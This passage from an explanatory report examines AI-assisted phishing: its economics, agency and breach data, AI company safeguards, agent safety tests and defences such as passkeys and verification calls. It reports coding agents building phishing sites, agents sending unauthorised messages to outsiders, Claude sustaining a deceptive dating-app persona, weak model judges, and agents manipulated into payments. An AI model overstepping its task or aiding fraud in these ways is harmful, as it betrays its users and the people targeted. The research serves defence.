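With k at $200 and v at $500, a fiftyfold cut in c still lowers the threshold fiftyfold, from 1.67% to 0.033%. But a victim with only $150 to steal is unprofitable at any message cost, because k alone is more than that. A gang may also be able to move only so many payments. If it can handle 20 a week, extra victims help only by letting it choose the richest 20.

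The risk of arrest is harder to estimate. Heiding and colleagues cite a 2016 simulation by Konradt and colleagues, which suggested that phishing was generally so unprofitable that only strongly risk-seeking people would do it. A larger campaign produces more complaints and evidence for the police. But AI might lower the risk somewhat, because a gang that needs fewer workers has fewer people who could inform on it.

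These costs weaken the prediction without reversing it. Cheaper messages should still lead to more attempts and a wider choice of targets, but theft won't grow in proportion if delivering the messages or moving stolen money limits the attacker. The model also leaves out spies, who want information and may not care whether an attack makes money.

### What the security agencies have reported

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining widely available hacking software, originally made for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. According to the NCSC, these systems work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and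 cost little to run. But the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

This fits the economic argument, since attacks became cheaper and more numerous. But it is weak evidence about phishing, because the NCSC's examples are forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs, which an attacker can exploit without deceiving anyone.

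The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide. ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI in general.) The activity it lists is also technical. The attackers mapped organisations' systems, probed login pages and tried common passwords on many accounts. The warning's advice does cover one form of deception, prompt injection through emails or invoices that a company's own AI tools read. Both agencies name the same hacking framework, ARTEX, so they may partly be describing the same wave of attacks.

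In an early assessment that looked ahead to 2025, the NCSC predicted that AI would make attackers better at reconnaissance and social engineering. In a later assessment, it judged that they were "almost certainly already using AI" for both.

Automated hacking is also easier to recognise than automated phishing. The NCSC describes the new hacking systems as noisy, and the FBI lists signs such as sudden bursts of network traffic and accounts created within seconds. A phishing email written by an agent may look just like one written by a person, and each recipient sees only one email. The agencies' focus on hacking may therefore partly reflect what they can detect.

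More AI-assisted hacking does not necessarily mean more hacking overall, because attackers may be using AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. Three weeks before the NCSC's November warning, Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was helping to uncover far more software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation.

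### Phishing's share of break-ins

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the largest public data set on break-ins, shows no growth in the share that involve phishing, although its data end in autumn 2025. That share should be growing if AI had made phishing much more effective than other methods. The report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, with data from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate attacks.

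Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Software flaws were the most common way in, at 31%, and stolen credentials accounted for 13%. The rise in software flaws' share isn't clear evidence of AI use either. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, and organisations had become slower to fix known flaws.

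Verizon counts pretexting separately, at 6%. In pretexting, an attacker invents a situation to build trust and then asks for something harmful, often by phone. This is closer to how a fake persona works than a single phishing email is. Verizon reports that attackers increasingly use pretexting to get into companies for ransomware and extortion, but doesn't attribute the rise to AI. Social engineering as a whole made up 22% of breaches in the 2024 edition and 17% in the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition gives both 16% and 17%.

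Phishing could be growing even if its share of breaches holds steady. If breaches of every kind doubled, phishing would stay at 16% but have twice as many victims. Verizon examined more breaches than in any earlier edition, but that count also depends on who contributes data, so it can't show how fast phishing is growing overall. Verizon also studies organisations, whereas the economic model predicts the biggest change among individuals and small businesses. A retired person who loses $300 to a tailored message won't appear in data on corporate breaches.

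Other data sets use different categories. Cisco Talos (2026), the security research arm of the network equipment company Cisco, found that phishing was the most common way attackers gained access in the incidents it investigated in the first quarter of 2026. It investigated these incidents because customers called for help, so they may not be typical. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, IBM found voice or text-message phishing in 17% of attacks and other social engineering, such as impersonating help desk staff, in 13%. Neither result separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

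Even a clear rise in phishing wouldn't prove that AI caused it. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that phishing incidents rose by more than 200% between 2019 and 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### What companies see of attackers' AI use

The cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reported, such as the invented journalists and the North Korean remote workers, prove that attackers use AI for deception. They aren't enough to estimate what share of phishing involves AI, because each company sees only what its own users do with its models and reports only the attackers it catches. Attackers who run open models on their own computers don't appear in these reports.

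Among the attackers in Verizon's report who used AI, the median researched or got AI help with 15 known techniques, and some did so for 40 or 50. Most of the AI-assisted work on malware and other tools was for well-known techniques, which matches the NCSC's account. Less than 2.5% of the malware cases involved techniques with at most one known example. These figures cover everything from choosing targets to writing malware, so they give little indication of how much AI has changed phishing in particular.

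Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) comes closest to supporting the economic prediction that criminals will attack a wider range of targets as the cost per target falls. It states that AI has made phishing and ransomware more efficient and that criminals now target everyone, "big or small". But Microsoft describes AI as adding to an existing trend, so it isn't clear how much of the change would have happened without AI.

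In early 2026, Cisco Talos documented a more specific case, in which attackers used Softr, an AI-based service for building web applications, in a phishing campaign against public administration. It was the first time the company had documented attackers using a particular AI tool in a phishing campaign. Scammers had been using chatbots for years by then, so the first such case probably came this late because investigators can rarely identify which tool attackers used.

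### How 14 clicks became an industry statistic

Microsoft (2025) reported in its October Digital Defense Report that AI-automated phishing emails had a click-through rate of 54%, compared with 12% for "standard attempts", and that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. News sites and security companies have repeated these figures as findings about phishing in general.

All three figures almost certainly come from the trial by Heiding and colleagues, whose preprint gave the same figures ten months earlier. In that trial, 14 of 26 volunteers (54%) clicked on the automated emails and 3 of 26 (12%) on the generic one. Articles about Microsoft's report also say that AI phishing is 4.5 times as effective. That ratio was apparently calculated from the rounded percentages, since the original counts give 4.7.

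The 54% figure lost its context in stages as it was repeated. A summary of Microsoft's report lists it beside a statistic based on 15.9 billion account-creation attempts, so a reader could easily assume that Microsoft had measured both on the same scale. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* took the numbers from an article in The Register and attributed them to Microsoft's report. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* repeated them for a general audience, with a headline that compared AI phishing with "human ones".

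In *Microsoft: AI makes phishing 4.5x more effective and far more profitable*, Paubox, which sells secure email, states that Microsoft's report "measured" the 54% and that the 12% was for emails "written manually". This reverses one of the trial's main results, because the human experts also wrote their email manually and it got 54% too. The 12% was for an adapted spam email.

These retellings made the figure misleading just by leaving out that it describes how 26 volunteers behaved in a study. Without that context, it sounds like the chance that an ordinary employee will click.

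Ordinary employees click much less in training exercises. Verizon's 2026 report gives median click-through rates of 1.4% for simulated phishing by email and 2% for simulations by voice or text message, according to Keepnet (2026), a security company that supplied some of Verizon's data. The 2% figure comes from only 35 campaigns, and these exercises didn't test AI. Still, a company that planned for a 54% click rate would expect 540 clicks from 1,000 emails, while the median email exercise would produce 14.

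### Why a message doesn't show who wrote it

Good grammar doesn't show that AI wrote a phishing email, although some people now treat it as evidence. The text may come from a native speaker, a translation program or a template that criminals have copied for years. Mistakes don't rule out AI either, because an attacker can edit a model's text or ask the model to include a few spelling errors. Many honest people also use AI to write their emails, so even proof that a model wrote a message wouldn't show that the message was fraudulent.

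Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to estimate how likely it was that a model had written each email in their collection. It was fairly good at telling AI-written emails from human ones, but better at recognising suspicious emails. It recognised emails by the older GPT-3.5 as AI-written more easily than those by newer models.

That makes it hard to measure what share of spam or phishing AI writes. A detector misses some AI-written emails and wrongly flags some human ones. If it flags a share f of all emails, catches a share a of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share b of the rest, the true share of AI-written emails is

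s = (f − b)/(a − b)

Suppose that a detector flags 35% of a batch of spam and wrongly flags 5% of human-written emails. If it catches 80% of AI-written emails, the true share is 40%. If it catches only 50%, the true share is 67%:

0.30/0.75 = 0.40  and  0.30/0.45 ≈ 0.67

Researchers can estimate how often the detector raises false alarms by running it on emails from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people wrote. They have no equivalent way to find out how many AI-written emails it misses, because criminals don't reveal which model they used or how much they edited the text. They can test the detector on emails they generate themselves, but these may differ from what criminals send. If newer models are harder to recognise, the share of emails an old detector flags could stay steady or fall while the true share of AI-written emails rises.

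Even an accurate figure for the AI-written share of spam wouldn't measure the AI-written share of phishing, because much spam is unwanted advertising. AI-written text also doesn't show that an agent ran the attack, since a person may only have asked a chatbot to correct one paragraph.

Investigators can learn more from evidence outside the message, which the recipient of a single email usually doesn't have. They may find the website it links to, as in the Softr case, or a server where the attacker left scripts and records. Insiders can describe how a gang works, as scam workers did in interviews with Gressel and colleagues. If the attacker used an AI company's model, the company can check the account's requests.

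## Safeguards in AI models and at the companies that run them

If an attacker uses an AI company's model, the company may be able to stop the attack before any message reaches the target. Companies combine several safeguards because each one leaves gaps.

| Safeguard | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | The conversation and any instructions from the app's operator | Anything the user does in other sessions or elsewhere |
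| Misuse classifiers | Messages on the topics they were built for | Other topics, and harmful requests that look ordinary |
| Limits on an agent's actions | Emails, purchases and sign-ups that the agent attempts with its own tools | Text that a person or another program sends |
| Account monitoring | Patterns across one customer's requests | Work spread over accounts that nobody has linked |
| Bans and shared reports | Accounts and websites already tied to an attacker | Attackers nobody has caught, and models on their own computers |

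### Why a harmful request can look ordinary

Salespeople, charities and job applicants all ask chatbots to write persuasive emails to particular people, and a fraudster can make the same request. The harm usually depends on something the model can't check, such as whether the sender works for the company named in the signature.

Fraud is also rare among such requests, so even an accurate filter would mostly flag honest people. Suppose, as an invented example, that one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, and that a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 fraudulent ones and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct:

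90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

A second, independent signal makes flags much more accurate. If the way an account was opened is an equally good signal, 81 fraudulent requests and about 100 honest ones have both signals. Flagging only those requests makes 45% of the flags correct. But the company has to look beyond the text of the request to find the second signal.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case where the conversations showed few signs of the deception. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and do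 other things Claude couldn't.

Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The company says that the studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and that the deception wasn't visible within any exchange. That explanation may excuse the model too much. The studio instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, and in a few cases the harm came up in the model's reasoning before it carried on. Still, a role-play app whose users know they are talking to an AI might give similar instructions. The studio turned role play into fraud by lying to its customers outside the conversations.

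### What refusals catch

Developers train models to decline harmful requests. This training works best when the harm is obvious. Anthropic found an Iranian attacker using Claude to build malware and a phishing portal aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the attacker split the work into smaller tasks. A single task may contain too little evidence of harm to justify a refusal.

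Stricter training also affects honest users. Anthropic reports that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Sonnet 5 also tends to ask earlier what a requested item is for. This question is a small inconvenience for honest users, but a fraudster can answer it with a lie.

### Forty models asked to build phishing websites

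*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* tested whether coding agents would build the website that a phishing link leads to. The study gave 40 models from eight companies five prompts each, for 200 attempts. In every attempt, the agent had to copy the same real website from a picture. The software approved the agent's commands automatically, so that the test would show what someone with no programming skills could get.

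According to the results, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium-3 refused, but according to the methods section, no model did. If those two refused every time, the models complied with the request in 190 of the 200 attempts, or 95%.

Many of those attempts still failed. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the finished site ran without errors, and the success rates they give for 37 of the models add up to 82 working sites in 185 attempts (44%). The Claude, Gemini and GPT models, which the coding software supported directly, built 58 working sites in 75 attempts. The other models built 24 in 110 attempts, and Grok models built 18 of those 24. The five Llama models built none, mostly because they described how to make the site instead of using the tools to make it. A low success rate in this study therefore usually reflects poor tool use and is weak evidence about a model's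 safeguards.

The researchers found that the number of tools a model used was the best predictor of both whether it built a working site and how closely the site matched the original. Models that worked for longer also made closer copies, while cost predicted almost nothing. The researchers did not look for what predicted compliance, and with only two models refusing, they would have had little to analyse. Tool use is partly a result of complying, since a model that refuses uses no tools and builds no site. The researchers suggest that heavy tool use might help reveal when an agent is copying a website, but agents doing legitimate web development also use many tools.

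### A joint test by government institutes

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that covered more than requests to copy a website. AI institutes and other public bodies from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK ran the test, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

Two unnamed models acted as agents in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Each model got 156 tasks per language, about half of them on fraud. Kenya contributed ten of the fraud tasks, which included phishing and impersonation. All the tools were simulated. In most fraud tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. Others contained a prompt injection, and the agent passed if it didn't carry out the injected instructions.

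The agents passed about 35% of the fraud tasks. Across fraud and leaks, the larger, closed model averaged 46% and the smaller, open-weight one 23%. The remaining 65% or so of the fraud tasks were not all completed frauds, because they include tasks that an agent started but stopped halfway and tasks that broke down before anyone could judge them.

The best pass rates for particular models and risks in this exercise were 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested models in conversation. Seah and colleagues caution that the two exercises used different models and tasks, but they think the results may point to greater safety problems when models act as agents. Differences between languages showed no consistent pattern. Only the larger model was safer in English than in other languages. Small gaps are weak evidence because each model was run only once in each language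 and the translated tools contained some errors.

Two other models and, separately, people judged the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, the larger model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. They generally disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The model judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another task, a model's assessment noted that the agent had begun the harmful work but still labelled the result an outright refusal. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both models were stricter than the people.

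Those error rates are a warning for companies that use models to watch for misuse, but they don't show how well the companies' own monitors work, because a company can train and adjust a monitor for one job. The human reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other, so some of the models' disagreements with them may not have been mistakes.

### Classifiers look for particular topics

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the model's tests and safeguards, describes a two-stage filter for conversations. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns a restricted topic. If it might, a second model identifies the kind of harm, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. In one comparison, the safeguards blocked 85% of high-risk hacking activity in OpenAI's coding agent and 87.5% in its personal agents.

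The restricted topics are biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fraudulent email that involves no malware or break-in may fall outside all three, however harmful it is. AISI had switched off similar filters for its July test, so that incident can't show how much they would have helped.

Anthropic has had difficulty judging users' intent in biology, where the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. It concludes that in such areas a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that only vetted users should get the most sensitive capabilities. That restriction would be hard to apply to persuasive emails, because almost everyone has an honest reason to write one.

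### Limits on what an agent may send

When an agent tries to send an email itself, the software that runs it can block the message. OpenAI gives its agents rules on when to get the user's approval, for example before sending certain messages or buying something. It also uses a second model to review some actions before they take effect.

OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised messages to outsiders was 12.9% without the approval rules and 8.4% with them. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 1.7% without the rules and 1.4% with them. Changing the model made a much bigger difference than adding the rules.

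These limits help when an agent oversteps its task, as in the UK test. They do little when the user is a fraudster, because the fraudster will approve the message. They also don't apply when the model only writes the text and someone else's software sends it, as in the dating apps.

The websites where an agent tries to open accounts have their own checks, but these sometimes fail. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who automated sign-ups at exchanges and marketplaces, got through their identity checks and stored the accounts for later use.

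### Watching accounts and banning them

Account monitoring can connect requests that look harmless individually. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may have software, and sometimes people, review it more closely. It can then monitor, restrict or ban the account. An app with many users can label each user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the whole app. As with the classifiers, the system card describes this process for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks.

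Anthropic uncovered a more fully automated phishing operation, run by a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group used AI workflows to research and register web addresses, set up servers, send phishing emails and check which ones had worked. People stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had taken email records from at least eight by the time monitoring exposed it.

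Attackers can make such patterns harder to spot by spreading their work across several accounts. Anthropic reports that one man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Unauthorised resellers also make the patterns harder to spot, because they mix many customers' requests in the same accounts.

Determined users soon get around bans. Anthropic banned the operators of an unauthorised platform for biology researchers in May 2026, and they were back within days. But replacing accounts takes money and time. If a new account costs R and sends n messages before the company bans it, bans add R/n to the cost of each message.

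The value of banning an attacker's account depends mostly on how early the ban comes. In the earlier example, a message costs ten cents and a victim loses $500, so the attack is profitable if it fools more than 0.02% of targets. Suppose a replacement account costs $20. If the company bans the account after 2,000 messages, the ban adds one cent per message and raises the threshold only to 0.022%. If it bans the account after 20 messages, the ban adds a dollar per message and raises the threshold to 0.22%.

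When companies share what they find, others can act on parts of an operation that they couldn't see themselves. The dating studio used other developers' models to edit pictures and suggest replies for its human workers, so Anthropic passed its findings to those developers. It also gave Apple and Google information about the apps.

### What developers publish about their own tests

The 2026 system cards include tests related to social engineering, but it is hard to tell from them how a model handles phishing. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks an agent to commit fraud. The jailbreak tests in its system card, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, cover biology, violence and hacking but have no category for fraud. Astra resisted 91.5% of the hacking prompts and Sol resisted 59.0%, but attackers had developed the prompts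 against older models, so the comparison favours the newer one.

Anthropic's test summaries for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5 both list malicious coding, malicious computer use, influence operations and prompt injection. Neither has a separate category for phishing, though some of the coding or computer-use tasks may involve it. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

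The closest thing to a test of fake personas is in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an unofficial summary, the model had to run an entire influence campaign on a simulated social network, despite moderators and opponents. In one of the two scenarios, the campaign tried to keep people from voting. The test was meant to measure ability, so it used a version of the model with less safety training and doesn't measure how often the public version would refuse. Swaying many voters is also a different task from winning one person's trust over several weeks.

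### Attackers can choose an open model

Attackers can avoid this monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own computers, and skilled attackers can retrain it to refuse fewer requests. One objection is therefore that safeguards at AI companies only inconvenience honest customers.

For single phishing emails, the objection is largely right. The Braunschweig researchers used small open models on their own hardware, and about one in ten recipients clicked. An attacker may not need an open model, since reporters got usable phishing emails from several commercial chatbots for the Reuters test. Banning an account also can't stop a finished system that runs without the company's models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a mass surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the platform ran on local models. Anthropic acknowledges that closing the account stopped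 the design work but not the platform.

Safeguards still make attackers' work harder and produce evidence, even if attackers can turn to free models. Many attackers in Anthropic's cases went to considerable trouble to keep using Claude, with false identities, resellers or stolen access keys. This suggests that a free model would not have served them equally well, though for some of them stolen access may simply have been cheaper than renting computers. This argument is stronger for long operations with many steps, which demand more of a model than writing one email does and give a company more chances to notice. The records that companies keep are also a rare source of detail on how attackers use AI. For example, a user of one of the dating apps could not have counted the 4,700 personas, even after becoming suspicious of one match.

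In the joint exercise, the open-weight agent passed half as many tasks as the closed one, but it was also smaller, so the result doesn't show whether open models are inherently less safe. When South Korea's institute compared models of different sizes, the larger ones generally passed more often, although one large model did worse on fraud than a smaller model from the same family.

No one knows, either, how much safeguards hinder attackers in practice. Attackers disappear from a company's data whether they give up or switch to an open model, so a company that detects less phishing can't tell from its own records which happened.

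## Protecting the people who receive the messages

Attackers can avoid AI companies' safeguards, so the people and organisations that receive the messages also need defences. Some defences work even if the recipient believes the message. Others depend on a person or a filter noticing that something is wrong, which gets harder as the writing improves.

### Logins that work only on the real site

A passkey replaces a password with a secret key that the user's phone, computer or password manager stores. A hardware key is a small separate device that does the same job. When someone registers with a site, the device creates a matching pair of keys for that site's address, sends the public key to the site and keeps the private one. At each login, the site sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

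The browser gives the device the address of the site requesting the login. A fake page has a different address, so the device has no key for it and signs nothing. Even if the user is fooled, the attacker gets nothing that works on the real site. Passwords and six-digit codes don't have this protection, because a person can type either into a fake page and the attacker can use it on the real site within seconds.

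Passkeys protect only the login. Many sites still let users fall back on a password or an emailed reset link, and an attacker can target those or call the help desk. A passkey can't help someone who runs a malicious file, because the attacker can then use accounts already open on that computer. The attacks on the axios maintainer and the second Binance engineer began with the target running such a file. An attacker who asks for a payment or an approval may not need a login.

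### Checking where an email came from

The sender of an email can put almost any address in the "From" line. Three standards help the receiving system check it. With SPF, a domain's owner, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. With DKIM, the sending server adds a signature that the receiver can check against a public key. DMARC links these checks to the address the recipient sees, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject emails that fail.

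A strict DMARC policy makes it hard for outsiders to send email from a bank's exact domain. But an attacker can register a similar domain, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it, and pass every check. Messages from a hacked account at the real bank also pass, as do messages from a fake persona's own webmail account, because the standards verify which domain sent a message, not whether the sender is honest.

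### Limiting what one approval can do

An organisation can also limit the damage when someone believes a false story. It can hold the first payment to a new bank account for a day, cap daily transfers, give employees access only to what they need, and require two people to approve large payments.

The second approval helps most if the two people decide independently. Suppose, as an invented example, that a false invoice would fool each of them 10% of the time. It then gets past both only 1% of the time:

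0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Suppose a payment needs two approvals, and the first person approves 10% of fraudulent requests. If the second person trusts the first and approves 60% of those, 6% of fraudulent requests get through. Requiring two approvals also doesn't help if the attacker controls both accounts. An attacker can get around a limit on single payments by asking for many small ones, so the limit should apply to the total.

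### Filters that read the message

Traditional filters rely heavily on known bad links, poor sender reputation and similarity to earlier phishing emails. An email written for one person may have none of these signs, and the university's filter in Braunschweig missed nearly all the test emails. A language model can also assess what the sender is asking for and whether the request makes sense.

Heiding and colleagues tested how well language models detect phishing, using 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. The models received each email's sender address, subject and text, and estimated how likely it was to be suspicious. With a threshold of 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. GPT-4o detected about a quarter of the phishing emails and flagged two legitimate ones.

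Claude caught all 301 AI-written phishing emails and all nine by human experts. It missed ten of the 53 everyday phishing emails from online databases, which the researchers had expected to be easy to catch. The same tool produced all the AI-written emails from the same instructions, which limits how far that result generalizes. Attackers who use other instructions, or who test their emails against Claude first, may do better.

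In a smaller test with 20 emails, models detected more phishing when the researchers asked how suspicious an email was than when they asked about its intention. But the question about suspicion also led some models, such as Mistral, to flag many legitimate emails. The researchers estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs $3 to $9, depending on the model.

### Why most alarms can be false

The test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to measure the false alarm rate. None were wrongly flagged, but the formula used for the click trials gives a 95% interval of 0% to 18%, so the true rate could plausibly be 1% or 10%.

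As with fraudulent requests to chatbots, even 1% is a lot when phishing is rare. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is phishing, and that a filter detects 97% of phishing and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are phishing and the filter catches 97 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate messages. Only about 9% of the flagged messages are therefore phishing:

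97 ÷ (97 + 999) ≈ 0.09

If one message in 100 were phishing, about half of the same filter's flags would be correct. In the test by Heiding and colleagues, 95% of the emails were phishing, so the results can't show how useful the flags would be in a normal inbox.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged messages. Security staff who check all 1,096 find nearly all the phishing and can ignore about 99% of the mail. But if the filter deletes what it flags, people lose about ten legitimate emails for every phishing email it stops. If it adds a warning instead, they see about ten false warnings for each correct one and may stop paying attention. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%, and researchers would need to test several thousand legitimate emails to confirm a rate that low.

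### A large trial of training

In embedded training, anyone who clicks on an employer's simulated phishing email lands on a page that explains the mistake. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The organisation randomly divided them into five groups. After a click, four groups saw different kinds of training page, and the fifth saw only an error message.

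Training reduced clicks by 1.7 percentage points on average. Counting each of the ten test emails equally, about 13.8% of the untrained group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. The choice of email made a much bigger difference: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. There was no significant link between how recently people had taken the compulsory annual security course and how likely they were to click.

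One reason for the small effect is that few people read the training. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, 75% of users spent a minute or less on it, and a third closed the page immediately. Employees who hadn't clicked never saw a training page but were still counted in the trained groups. The 1.7-point effect may therefore understate how much the page helps someone who reads it, but it fairly measures what the employer gets from the programme.

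People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email. They may have learned something from the training, or people who finish it may already be more careful. Among people who completed the static training pages, those who had done more training clicked more often.

### The strongest evidence for training

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit in a randomised study of 4,554 employees at one company. Each employee received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Employees failed a test if they submitted login details. The table covers those who failed at least one of the first two tests, because they still had time to improve.

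| What happened after a failed test | People | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and nobody told them | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page immediately | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

About ten people in the untrained group failed all three tests, compared with one in the group that received immediate training. The difference is statistically significant, but the counts are small, and a six-week study can't show whether the benefit lasts. The warning email worked about as well as the training page, though it taught people nothing about recognising phishing. After a second failure, people who got warnings also had to take a course, which made no clear difference. Lain and colleagues conclude that training works mainly by reminding people of the threat. Rewards for reporting phishing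 had no measurable effect.

Other evidence for training is weaker. In Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, unsafe actions at 20 companies fell from 8.5% to 4.2% after the start of compulsory training. But the study had no untrained group, and success rates for its 31 email templates ranged from 0% to 36%, so easier emails could explain part of the drop. The researchers also found that about 70% of people who failed once never failed again. Many wouldn't have done so without training either. The average failure rate was 5.1% and nobody received more than ten emails, so a typical person who failed the first would have had a 62% chance of passing the other nine:

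0.949⁹ ≈ 0.62

For someone who failed the fifth of ten emails, the chance of passing the rest is 77%.

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined the results of 69 studies of security training in general. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar measures by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The estimated effect on behaviour was about a third as large (95% interval from slightly below zero to 0.80 standard deviations), so people can do well in a phishing quiz without becoming much safer.

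Training may be more useful for encouraging people to report phishing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated campaigns among 19,341 university employees, who reported 5.6% of the emails. If 50 people receive the same email and each has a 5.6% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 94%. But if an agent writes a different email to each person, a report about one may not help security staff find and delete the rest.

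### Spelling mistakes and other clues

Advice to look for spelling mistakes used to help because many phishing emails had them and few business emails did. Suppose that 60% of phishing emails and 5% of legitimate ones contained obvious mistakes. An email without mistakes was then less than half as likely to be phishing as an email picked at random, because 40% of phishing emails and 95% of legitimate ones had none. If language models cut the share of phishing emails with mistakes to 5%, clean writing says nothing either way:

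0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.42  and  0.95/0.95 = 1

People who still trust an email because its spelling is good are worse off than people who ignore spelling. In the 101-person trial, participants cited presentation, which included spelling and grammar, as a reason for trust as often for AI-written emails as for expert-written ones.

Looking for urgent or authoritative wording may not help much either, since Tóth and colleagues found no meaningful link between such wording and an attack's success. Appeals for help and messages that seemed to come from inside the company worked slightly better, but all the correlations were very weak. Hydari and colleagues found that training pages that marked the clues in an email modestly increased people's tendency to click again. Pages that urged reporting phishing, or explained the emotions and mental shortcuts that attackers exploit, largely removed that tendency.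 The researchers compared existing campaigns and didn't assign the pages at random, so other differences between the campaigns may have contributed.

### Confirming through a channel you already know

The request itself is the most reliable thing for a recipient to check. If a message asks for money, a password, new access or a change of bank details, the recipient can confirm it through a channel they knew before the message arrived. For example, a school fair treasurer who receives a new account number for the caterer can call the number on last year's invoice instead of the one in the email, which the attacker may answer.

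This check works however well the message is written. An agent can copy the caterer's tone and mention the right date, but it still doesn't control the caterer's phone. The treasurer should call even when nothing seems suspicious. A rule that every change of bank details needs a call also makes it easier to question a message that seems to come from the boss. When Heiding and colleagues asked language models how to respond to suspicious emails, the models gave similar advice.

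Confirmation fails if the attacker has also taken over the other channel or has an accomplice there. It also requires a real person to contact. The axios maintainer could have discovered the deception by calling the company whose founder the attackers impersonated. The company in the Binance interviews didn't exist, so a search for an independent contact could at best have found nothing, which is a reason to stop. A stranger who offers to help with a software project may have no employer or earlier acquaintance the maintainer could ask.

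Each check takes a few minutes, so people won't check every message. Checking makes most sense when acting on a request would be expensive or hard to reverse.

### When an AI agent reads the mail

Some people now let AI agents read their email, make purchases and reply on their behalf. An attacker can then deceive the agent instead of its user, for example by telling it that a relative needs money for surgery. Unlike prompt injection, this doesn't require hidden instructions.

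*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, in a simulated world of payment, shopping, work and other apps. Another model, GPT-5.4, played the attacker and tried to win the agent's trust over a long conversation. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised payment or gave away sensitive information such as a password. Attack success ranged from 16.9% to 84.3% across the 11 models tested in Chinese, and from 38.8% to 94.4% across the ten of them also tested in English.

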